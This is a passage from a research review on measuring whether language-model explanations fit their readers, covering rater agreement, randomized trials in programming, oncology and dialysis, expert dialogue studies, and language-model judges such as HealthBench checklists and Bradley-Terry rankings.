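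The danger may be greater for patients. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI assistance. When they saw explanations, the lay people became more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. An explanation could therefore satisfy patients and still make them too trusting, and their satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem.

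### Few raters and disagreement

Many of these studies involve so few people that one person's taste can look like a difference between groups. In *Mind the Prompt*, personalized explanations of the construction plan raised AI experts' scores 21 times and lowered them 10 times, while domain experts' scores rose 3 times and fell 7 times. Only four domain experts took part, and each gave three scores, so three people could have produced all seven decreases. This makes the result weak evidence that finance staff dislike personalized explanations. In the farm scenario, the same four people's scores rose 4 times and fell 5 times. The researchers say they need more participants with this profile to confirm the trend.

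A large number of responses doesn't solve the problem if they come from a few people. If each person gives m responses, and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same person, then n responses are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the second *ELI-WHY* study, each participant answered five questions, so the 200 responses per group came from about 40 people. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth about 111 independent responses, and the margin of error on the 19 percent for physics graduates would grow from 5 points to 7. That is still precise enough to show that the figure is low. In the task-plan study, five people gave 180 responses per scenario. With the same correlation, these would be worth only about 23, and the margin of error on the 49.8 percent for the construction site would be about 20 points. The true figure for computer scientists in general could then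 be close to guessing.

Low rater agreement is a further problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each assign 60 percent of texts to high school and 20 percent to each of the other two levels. Choosing at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 44 percent of texts (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). If they actually agree on 60 percent, κ is (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.56, or about 0.29, which is low. When raters favor one category, as the outside judges of GPT-4's explanations did, much of their agreement can be due to chance.

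Among outside judges, this kind of disagreement is mostly noise, and it makes a model look worse at adapting than it is. If a quarter of the answers were random guesses among three levels, judges would answer correctly only 83 percent of the time even if every explanation were perfectly tailored. Using more judges per text and defining the levels more clearly would help.

When intended readers disagree about an explanation, they may all be right. Two people with the same degree can know different things, so an explanation of sleep may be new to one psychologist and familiar to another. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues took no majority vote in their second study. If three of five readers learn something from an explanation and two do not, a majority vote would produce the label "informative" and lose the other two ratings. Finding out what those two readers already knew would be more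 useful, because a model that adapts to individuals would need that information to write them a better explanation.

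## Measuring what readers understand and do afterwards

Readers can say whether an explanation seemed clear or told them something new, but they can't reliably say whether they understood the subject. In its reader ratings, *ELI-WHY* counted GPT-4's explanation as a success for the participant who learned from it the false claim that people yawn for lack of oxygen. A test question about why people yawn would have revealed the mistake.

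### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 314 patients compared short versions of ten reports, one written by radiologists and one by ChatGPT-4, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT-4's version in 63.3 percent of 2,965 comparisons. They also rated it highly for comprehensibility 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for the radiologists' version. The reports ranged from normal results to findings highly suspicious of cancer. A patient could have mistaken a suspicious finding for a harmless one and still rated the text as clear, so these ratings can't show whether patients understood the reports correctly.

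Other studies have measured both readers' opinions of a text and their understanding of it. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* used a questionnaire to collect patients' opinions of ChatGPT's simplified reports and multiple-choice questions to test their understanding. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* asked 99 people eight factual questions about each hospital summary they read and two about their impressions of it. But the factual questions include "Do you know your diagnosis?", and a reader who is wrong about the diagnosis can still confidently answer yes. Asking "What is your diagnosis?" would be a better test because the answer could be checked against the summary.

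Even a good test can't show by itself that tailoring helped, because readers may have already known the answers or might have learned as much from a generic explanation. Researchers need to randomly assign readers to a tailored or generic explanation of the same thing and give everyone the same test. Without random assignment, the keenest readers might choose the tailored version and do better because they are keen. The same model should write both explanations, since comparing a model's tailored text with a doctor's generic one changes the author as well as the tailoring.

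Researchers often report the result as Cohen's d:

d = (average of the tailored group − average of the generic group) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is 64 per group for a medium effect and 400 for a small one.

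### Three randomized trials

Three trials from 2026 randomly assigned students or patients to different explanations. All three used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the leading models.

| Trial | Readers | What the groups received | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 971 first-year students | Three varied explanations or three generic ones | 88.8% and 87.8% correct on a multiple-choice question |
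| Breast cancer | 133 patients | The model's plain-language summaries or the original ones | No overall difference |
| Kidney disease | 42 patients | A chatbot with the patient's clinical data, one without it, or no chatbot | Lower need for information with the data than without it (d = −0.86) |

Only the kidney trial isolates the effect of tailoring. The programming trial tested variety, and the breast cancer trial tested whether a model could replace a human author.

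The programming trial in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used short recursive programs, in which a function calls itself on a smaller version of the problem. Some students read one explanation of what the code does, one of the concept behind it and one of its goal. Others read three nearly identical answers to a single prompt, "Explain what this code does in plain text". Each student saw two programs and answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about each.

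The percentages in the table are for the first program, which adds up a list of numbers. The multiple-choice question was so easy that neither set of explanations could improve scores much. For one of the other programs, the paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent about which group did better.

The open question about the first program asked students to compare recursion with a loop. Of the students given varied explanations, 47.9 percent answered correctly, compared with 40.2 percent of those given generic ones. The gap was also about 8 points for the other two programs. The advantage was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095), although the abstract calls it consistent. Reliably detecting a rise from 40 to 48 percent would take about 640 students per group. This trial had about 390 per group because many students didn't give usable open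 answers.

If the gap is real, it may have come from what the explanations covered. One of the varied explanations discussed recursion as a general method, the topic of the open question, while the generic ones described the same program three times. Everyone in the varied group got the same three texts, whether or not they had met recursion before, so the result provides little evidence about fitting an explanation to a reader. Variety might still help when a model knows nothing about the reader, since one of the three explanations may suit them. Students' ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly either.

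The breast cancer trial took place at a hospital in Split, Croatia. The patients, whose cancer had not spread, read about psychological support and exercise during treatment. Of the 133 patients, 67 read Croatian summaries published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, and 66 read summaries that ChatGPT-4o wrote. The main outcome was how strongly the patients intended to use what the summary described, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision.

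None of these measures differed significantly overall, but a trial of this size can miss a real difference. The researchers ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The tests showed that the two kinds of summary were equivalent for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. On psychological support, patients were significantly more confident after reading ChatGPT's summary. The equivalence tests are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers added them afterwards. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could use a model to draft such summaries and have an expert check them. Both versions addressed patients in general, so the trial could not show whether a summary written for an individual patient would have worked better.

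### A chatbot that knows the patient's potassium

For the kidney trial in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots for people on dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys can't. Both used GPT-4o and looked up passages in the same library of medical guidelines before answering. Only the personalized chatbot had information on the patient's laboratory results, other illnesses and medicines, along with safety rules for using that information.

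When asked "Can I eat bananas?", the general chatbot answered that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalized one first asked for the patient's latest potassium level. Given a high value, 5.8, it advised against bananas and suggested alternatives with portion sizes.

After four weeks, patients rated how much information they needed about their medicines and about their diet, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). On both questions, the average was 2.93 with the personalized chatbot and 3.86 with the general one. This difference of 0.93 points, or 0.86 standard deviations, is a large effect. But with 14 patients in each group, the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.63 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. By the rule of thumb above, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects larger than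 about 1.07 standard deviations. A smaller effect usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has inflated it, so small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

The two questions also provide less evidence than two separate results would. In each of the two chatbot groups, the medicines and diet questions have the same average and standard deviation. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to patients answering the two questions similarly, not to a data-entry error. They may be right, but similar answers don't normally produce identical averages for both questions in two separate groups.

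The third group, which had no chatbot, averaged 3.71 for medicines and 3.57 for diet. The personalized chatbot did not do significantly better than no chatbot, and the general chatbot did slightly worse. Personalization may therefore look better partly because the general chatbot did badly, perhaps by raising questions that it didn't settle. The groups also differed by chance at the start, which the main analysis adjusts for. The need for information about medicines averaged 3.8 among patients who got the personalized chatbot and 2.9 among those who got the general one. The paper also emphasizes that this need fell by 0.87 points with the personalized chatbot and rose by 0.96 with the general one, but some of that change was probably high and low scores moving back towards the average.

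Patients with the personalized chatbot felt less need for information, but scores on a 28-question test of kidney knowledge did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients' confidence in managing their disease and how well they said they followed their treatment also did not differ significantly. Trust in the personalized chatbot averaged 3.57 out of 5, which was not significantly different from 3.86 for the general one.

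The tailoring may still have worked. A patient who learns to avoid bananas this week has a useful answer, even if they learn nothing about kidneys in general. A knowledge test that is the same for everyone wouldn't measure this. It would be better to ask patients which foods they themselves can eat, and better still to measure the potassium in their blood a few months later. Hwang and colleagues propose a larger trial with such blood tests.

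The chatbot's data also left out what patients already knew. Two interviewees who had the personalized chatbot, which fitted its advice to their blood tests, complained that it told them only things they had learned in their years on dialysis. Across both chatbot groups, 9 of the 10 patients with the shortest time on dialysis were among the more frequent users, compared with 5 of the 18 others.

### What students would do next

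One of the two patient trials asked patients what they intended to do, and the other asked how well they had followed their treatment, so neither observed what patients did. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues used a simulation to try to estimate the effect of students' choices.

Their system starts with a model that uses five weeks of a student's activity to predict whether they will pass an online course. Standard methods then pick out the features that mattered to the prediction, such as how regularly the student studied. A language model turns these into advice, following one of several theories of explanation, mostly from the social science literature Miller surveyed. One prompt, for example, includes an instruction to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control.

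The researchers recruited 114 university students online and told them that the explanations were about their own performance. The students preferred iLLuMinaTE's explanations to the standard ones 89.52 percent of the time. Three of the four explanations in each choice came from iLLuMinaTE, so students choosing at random would have preferred it 75 percent of the time. The students did like the new explanations better, and rated one type 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the standard ones. But the standard explanations were a weak comparison because they came from tools designed for people who know machine learning.

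Students then picked one of ten actions for the following week. The most popular were studying more regularly and attempting more problems, and the least popular was solving quizzes faster. To simulate the effect, Swamy and colleagues took records of student behavior, increased the features that matched the chosen action and used a prediction model to estimate the students' performance again. For students who preferred iLLuMinaTE's explanations, predicted performance rose by 13.5 to 20.7 percent on average, depending on which standard method selected the features.

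No student studied more in this experiment. The prediction model had learned that students who work regularly tend to pass, perhaps partly because they are more motivated or have more free time. Making one student's record look more regular would raise the prediction even if regular study did nothing for that student. It is also unclear how much the explanations influenced the choices, since most students would probably guess that attempting more problems is a good idea. A comparison group that chose from the same ten actions without reading an explanation would have helped to measure that influence. A real trial could send the explanations to students in a course and count the problems they attempted the next week.

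### Finding out what the listener knows

Some patients who used the general kidney chatbot still got tailored answers by telling it about themselves. One asked 89 questions in four weeks because the first answers were often too general. In a conversation, the explainer can ask what the reader knows instead of guessing, as the writer of a single explanation must.

Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, studied how human experts do this. They used 65 conversations from the video series that Gaszczyk discusses, covering 13 subjects, such as black holes and origami, and five levels of listener, from child to colleague. Five annotators labeled each of the 1,550 turns by its subject, its type (such as a question or a statement that gives information) and its role in the explanation (such as testing what the listener already knows).

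Informing statements made up 34.0 percent of turns with children, and this rose steadily to 52.9 percent with colleagues. Checking questions, which the experts used mostly to find out what the listener knew or had understood, became less common. Related subjects came up in 8.4 percent of turns with children and 30.9 percent with colleagues.

Experts may check more when they expect the listener to know less. But the percentages include both speakers' turns, and a colleague has much more to say about black holes than a five-year-old does, so some of the rise in informing statements may come from the listeners. The annotators also agreed only moderately on the type of turn, with a kappa of 0.49. Nobody tested the listeners, so the conversations show how experts explain on camera but not whether the listeners understood.

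Ordinary explainers seem to check what the other person knows and understands much less often than experts do. Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, collected 399 conversations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Only 0.5 percent of turns tested what the other person already knew, compared with 7.2 percent in the expert videos. Another 0.5 percent tested whether they had understood, compared with 3.6 percent in the videos. The setting may explain part of the difference, because someone who posts a question on a forum has already said something about what they don't know.

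Three annotators scored each conversation from 1 (no visible understanding) to 5 (clear understanding). About a quarter of the conversations got the lowest score and another quarter the highest. Unexpectedly, turns that tested knowledge or understanding appeared mostly in conversations with low scores. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers started testing only after an explanation had failed. This is plausible, but there were only 17 turns of each kind. The researchers also left out conversations with fewer than six turns, which excluded most of the cases where the first explanation worked.

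They then trained language models to predict the score. Always guessing the mean score would give an average error of 1.42 points. The best model's average error was 1.05 points when it received the text and labels for each turn, and 1.17 with the text alone. The labels help, but an error of about one point on a five-point scale is still large. The model did nearly as well with only the first 70 percent of a conversation, so such a system might one day warn an explainer that the explanation is going badly.

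The scores are guesses about what someone else understood, as the paper acknowledges. Of the turns that expressed disagreement, 59 percent were in conversations with the lowest score, while turns that expressed agreement were most common in conversations with the highest. But someone may understand an explanation and still think it is wrong, or write "makes sense, thanks" after giving up, so a model trained on these scores could learn to recognize polite endings rather than understanding.

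### Telling a model to check

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether a model explains better when told to behave more like the experts in the videos, in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025). This work came before the steering experiments described earlier. They had 277 people talk to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, for up to 15 minutes about black holes, the stages of sleep or the board game Quarto. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to explain the subject. In the enhanced prompt, they also told it to find out what the person understood and adjust its explanations accordingly.

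Participants rated their own understanding before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also took a test with 14 questions on facts and concepts and five on applying what they had learned. They didn't take the test beforehand because the questions might have taught them something.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding before (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
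| Self-rated understanding after (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Questions on facts and concepts | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions on using the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| How well the model involved and adapted to them (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The enhanced prompt changed the conversation. The model asked more questions and gave shorter replies, and participants wrote more messages and did more of the explaining themselves. They also noticed the difference, as the last row shows, but they did about equally well on the tests. A study based only on participants' ratings of how well the model adapted would have found a clear improvement that the tests did not confirm.

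The model may have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 conversations with the enhanced prompt, the person indicated that they hadn't understood. On a readability formula, the model's next explanations were on average about 14 percent easier to read for black holes and 15 percent easier for sleep, but 38 percent harder for the game Quarto. However, someone confused about the rules of a game may need an example more than shorter words. Fichtel and colleagues also read nine conversations closely and found that the model's adjustments were superficial.

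They infer that the enhanced prompt helped some people because scores were more spread out with it. But more people also did worse, and the standard deviation rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People who explained more during the conversation tended to score higher, which fits earlier research showing that explaining something to yourself helps you learn it. They could also have scored higher because they already knew more about black holes, and without a test beforehand, we can't distinguish between these explanations. A few questions on the same subject, different from those in the final test, would have measured prior knowledge without giving away the answers.

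## Using language models as judges

The kidney trial took four weeks to compare three conditions in 42 patients. In that time, a model judge could evaluate hundreds of thousands of explanations. It can score each one, choose between two, or check one against a list of criteria that people wrote.

### Scores from an imagined reader

Researchers usually make a score depend on the reader by telling the judge to play that reader. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, and in each role rate explanations of machine learning predictions from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The explanations were mostly lists of the features behind a prediction, not prose. The end user's prompt included "You just want a clear, simple explanation".

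The role accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in simplicity ratings, but only 7 percent of the variation in faithfulness ratings. This makes sense, because only simplicity depends on who reads the explanation. The faithfulness ratings may not mean much, though, because they had a correlation of −0.13 with a test that removes the features cited as important in an explanation and measures how much the prediction changes.

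As a check, 48 people each rated six explanations of a single case about whether a customer would leave a phone company. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's. The judge can apparently rank a handful of explanations much as people do, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 playing an end user rates like a real one. The researchers had told it in the prompt what end users want, so its low ratings for complicated explanations partly reflect their assumption.

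### Choices and the Bradley-Terry model

Like human raters, model judges differ in how generously they use a scale, so researchers sometimes ask them instead which of two texts suits the reader better. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a single scale. It gives each text a strength, and the probability that the judge prefers text A to text B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

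where a and b are the strengths of the two texts. If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 percent, and a lead of 2 makes it 88 percent.

Suppose a judge comparing explanations of antibiotics for parents picks A over B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B over C in 20 of 30. The odds for A over B are 3 to 1, so a − b is ln 3, or 1.10. The odds for B over C are 2 to 1, so b − c is ln 2, or 0.69. Adding the two differences puts A 1.79 ahead of C, so the model predicts that the judge would pick A over C 86 percent of the time, though nobody has compared them. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so researchers often set the average strength to 0.

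A single scale can hide differences between readers. If hurried parents prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, and an equal number of careful parents prefer B to A 80 percent of the time, the two texts get the same strength. A study of how well texts fit their readers therefore needs to estimate strengths separately for each audience.

### One prediction, three audiences

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) calculated separate strengths for patients, clinicians and data scientists. Their system, XstrAI, explains a prediction of diabetes or stroke to all three groups. Simple machine learning models make the predictions, and a standard method called SHAP gives each feature, such as age or body mass index, a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

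XstrAI first puts the prediction, the SHAP values and some rules, such as limits on causal claims, into a file that stays the same for every audience. For each audience, the open model Qwen3.6 plans the order, tone and warnings of the explanation, then writes it. A different model, Gemma 4, checks that the text matches the file, keeps the direction and relative size of each feature's effect, doesn't present the prediction as a diagnosis, gives no treatment advice and suits the reader. It can send a text back up to twice. In one stroke case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, when both had pushed the prediction the other way. Gemma 4 detected the mistake and returned the draft for correction.

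The researchers compared XstrAI with 11 baselines that used the same evidence. Two were single prompts that named no audience, one for each of the two models. Six were single prompts that each named one of the three audiences, again with both models. Two added a reviewer to a prompt that named no audience, and one of these also had automatic checks. The last was Explingo, an earlier system whose explanations averaged only 38 words.

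Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 acted as judges and first matched XstrAI's three explanations of each case to the three audiences. Every judge matched every text correctly across 208 cases, whereas guessing would get all three texts in a case right one time in six. People judging the explanations in *ELI-WHY* named the intended level only about half the time, but they saw one text at a time.

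The judges had an easy task because they could identify XstrAI's text for patients by looking for the one without measurements such as blood sugar. They also didn't try to match the baselines' texts to audiences, so a single prompt for each audience might have scored 100 percent too.

Next, the judges ranked all 14 texts for each case (11 from the baselines and three from XstrAI) by how well they suited each audience. Musicco and colleagues converted these rankings into Bradley-Terry strengths. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the judges agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

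| Audience | XstrAI's place | Strongest baseline | Agreement (diabetes, stroke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | First, with about 84% of wins over the runner-up | Single prompt naming patients | 0.87, 0.82 |
| Clinicians | First, with about 85% of wins over the runner-up | Single prompt naming no audience | 0.34, 0.45 |
| Data scientists | Third | Single prompt naming data scientists | 0.90, 0.86 |

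Only three of the 14 texts were for patients, and the judges put those three at the top. Their close agreement may therefore be mostly about which texts were meant for patients, not which of those three was best.

For clinicians, the runner-up was a text written for no particular audience, so naming clinicians in a single prompt didn't help, at least with Gemma. The judges also agreed much less in their rankings for this audience. Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles rather than noise, but the rankings can't distinguish between the two. XstrAI beat the runner-up 85 percent of the time, so the judges must have mostly agreed on first place and probably disagreed about the rest.

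XstrAI's texts for patients were less accurate about the prediction than the single-prompt texts they beat. GPT-5.4-mini extracted the direction of each feature's effect from the texts. The extracted directions matched the SHAP values about 70 percent of the time for XstrAI, compared with 99 percent for the single prompts that named patients. Vague wording, rather than error, may explain some of this gap. XstrAI also moved features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the order by 0.6 places on average. Many patients would want to hear about those first, but they could wrongly conclude that their weight mattered more to the prediction than their age.

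Fifteen people, five for each audience, then rated XstrAI's explanations for their own group from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Clear | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust in the system | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The participants didn't see the baselines' texts, so we can't tell whether they shared the judges' preferences. The "patients" were lay people who rated whether an explanation would help them understand their own health situation, although it described someone else's. Their neutral rating for trust may have been appropriate, because the diabetes model was right only 68 percent of the time and the stroke model 77 percent.

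### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad question with many narrow ones, such as whether a reply tells the user to call for help. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates health advice, yes-or-no checklist judgments agreed more closely with medical experts (a kappa of 0.79) than a judge's overall scores did (0.43).

OpenAI released HealthBench, a large test of this kind, in May 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. One of the seven conversation themes, "expertise-tailored communication", tests whether a model adjusts its language and depth to a layperson or a health professional.

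Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through several scoring examples in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available, and a negative result counts as 0. In one example, a user writes that "my hemophilia patient" has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's pressure is dropping despite treatment.

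| Criterion | Points | Reply's points |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | 10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | 7 | 7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | 8 | 0 |

The reply earns −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, so its score is 0. If it had opened by telling the user to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. This conversation is from the emergencies theme, but scoring works the same way in the tailoring theme.

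Checklists have an advantage in judging whether an explanation fits its reader. The physicians know who is asking when they write the criteria, so the judge doesn't have to imagine what a nurse, for example, would want. The criterion about fluids makes sense for a professional, but a relative at home couldn't give them. However, the criteria for laypeople are based on what physicians think laypeople need, much as the reference explanations in Situation-Based Explanation were based on what researchers thought teachers wanted.

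The overall scores are a weak measure of tailoring because they combine all seven themes. A model could raise its total by giving more complete advice without getting better at telling a nurse from a worried parent. At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, Grok 3 scored 0.54, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI also reported that o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians, but noted that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own, which it may have favored.

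More recent scores cover HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. In a February 2026 revision, Ravichandran and colleagues list GPT-5 at 0.46, GPT-5.1 at 0.40 and GPT-5.2 at 0.42, so the newer versions scored slightly lower. They report 0.68 for DR. INFO, their own company's product. These models all predate the leading ones of late 2026.

Physicians have checked some of GPT-4.1's grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison and got nearly the same result, 0.707 compared with the earlier 0.709, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

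But this check covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria each applied to only one conversation. Those criteria probably depend most on who is asking, and nobody has compared GPT-4.1's decisions on them with physicians' in the same way.

The physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but in only 13 percent when the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself, the same as when there was no uncertainty. If a message doesn't reveal whether its writer is a nurse or a parent, each physician has to guess whom the answer should fit. Malaviya and colleagues likewise found that judges agreed more when they had details about the asker. However, missing information explained only about 3 percent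 of the variation in disagreement, so better descriptions of the asker would probably not remove most of it.

### Which people a judge agrees with

A judge that agrees with physicians may not agree with patients. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports an extreme case with summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ratings of one model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

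Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. From the smallest Qwen judge to one 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings never exceeded 0.06.

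It isn't clear why the groups differed. The experts saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones, while the crowdworkers worked alone. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the article but hardly at all on which of 16 systems had summarized it, so the crowdworkers may have been rating the news story more than the summary. If so, a judge that agreed with them wouldn't help anyone choose a summarization system.

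A language-model judge's correlation of 0.55 with experts is weak evidence that ordinary newspaper readers would like the summaries it rates highly. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal this problem, because the raters within each group did. Researchers who want a model to judge explanations for patients should compare its ratings with patients' ratings, and they should say who the human raters were when reporting agreement.

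Even when the right people rate the explanations, pooling their ratings can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose that three hurried readers give a long explanation 2 out of 5 and three careful readers give it 4. The median is 3, which nobody gave. A judge that gives it 3 matches the pooled rating perfectly, even if it can't distinguish hurried readers from careful ones.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured a related effect using 400 messages about code changes. Six volunteers had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the 200 messages that divided them most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the volunteers' agreement with each other was 0.40. This comparison is unfair to the volunteers because taking the median removes much of the individual variation that remains when two people are compared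 directly. When He and colleagues compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

Evaluating only disputed texts can also make a judge falsely appear to beat the human raters. These texts are chosen because their raters disagreed, so those raters will look far apart, and anyone else will tend to fall nearer the middle. A study by He and colleagues showed this with summaries of code by putting a human rater in the judge's place. On the disputed summaries, that person appeared to beat the other raters by more than GPT-4-turbo did.

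Newer judges were no better overall. On all 400 messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 to 0.64 for agreement with the median rating, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for a volunteer. The comparison is somewhat biased toward GPT-4, because the original study had chosen it and its prompt as the best of several on this task. Still, the results don't support assuming that a stronger model will judge more like a person.

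### Long explanations and invented ones

Model judges can also share people's biases. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models and 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the explanations from 18 prompts, which gave it different information about the viewer and the system. The people rated explanations from five of these prompts. Both the models and the people had to imagine choosing a film on a Friday evening after recently watching three others.

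The people disagreed with each other more than the models did. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.66, compared with 0.08 to 0.24 between two people's, depending on the prompt. The models didn't agree closely on exact ratings, though. Averaging several model judges would produce a fairly stable ranking, but many individual viewers wouldn't share it.

People and language models both gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The correlation between rating and word count was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for models. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that a readability formula scored as harder to read, and this tendency was stronger in the models (the correlation with reading ease was −0.53 for models and −0.31 for people).

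Length may not be the only reason. Of the five prompts that people rated, only one gave the writing model the actual path from the viewer's history to the recommended film. Its explanations were about 28 words long and got the lowest average ratings from both people (3.12 out of 5) and models (2.61). The explanations people rated highest averaged 3.63 from people and 3.55 from models. They came from a prompt that said nothing about the viewer's history or how the system worked, so the writing model invented preferences, as OPT had invented reviews of the helmet. The short explanations may have been rated lower because the true reason was dull, or because the explanations with invented preferences sounded more personal.

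Whatever its cause, a preference for length is a serious problem for judging fit, because the judge might choose the careful customer's explanation of the helmet for the hurried customer as well. Comparing the judge with human raters might not expose this, because raters who are not in a hurry may have the same preference. A more informative test would be to show the judge the same short and long explanations twice, once for a reader with 20 seconds and once for a reader with five minutes. If it favors the long one equally often both times, the reader's situation isn't affecting its choice.

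## What the tests show about a model's reasoning

Suppose a model writes a short explanation of the helmet for the hurried customer and a long one for the careful customer, and both customers are satisfied. The model may have reasoned about its readers, but their satisfaction doesn't prove it. A person who explains antibiotics to a child and then to a nurse has to know how antibiotics work, have some idea of what each listener already knows, and decide what to include. A model that adapts its explanations just as well may do the same.

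A model could reproduce the style that usually goes with the word "child" or "nurse" without keeping track of what any reader knows, because its training text includes a lot written for children and a lot written for nurses. Most of the results so far fit both this simpler account and the account in which the model tracks the reader's knowledge. For example, GPT-4's *ELI-WHY* explanations described more mechanisms as the reader's education rose, but textbooks do that too.

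A test can separate the two accounts by keeping the reader's label the same and changing what the reader knows. For example, two nurses might ask why a doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, and one has just implied that antibiotics kill viruses. A model that only matches the label "nurse" would give both the same answer, while a model that keeps track of its reader would correct that nurse's mistake.

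Another test is to swap the two nurses' explanations. If each nurse learns more from the explanation written for them than from the other's, the model must have used some information about each of them. If both learn more from the same explanation, that one is just better.

### A teacher with a limited budget

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) came close to this kind of test by using a second language model, the student, as the reader. The student answers yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each question, it either writes its own explanation before answering or receives one from a teacher model. The teacher's explanations supply background facts without giving away the answer. The teacher can explain only a fixed share of the questions, called its budget, so it has to decide which ones are worth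 explaining.

The main experiment used two small open models, Flan-T5-Large as the student and the larger Flan-T5-XL as the teacher. The student got 58 percent of the questions right by itself and 63 percent when the teacher explained all of them.

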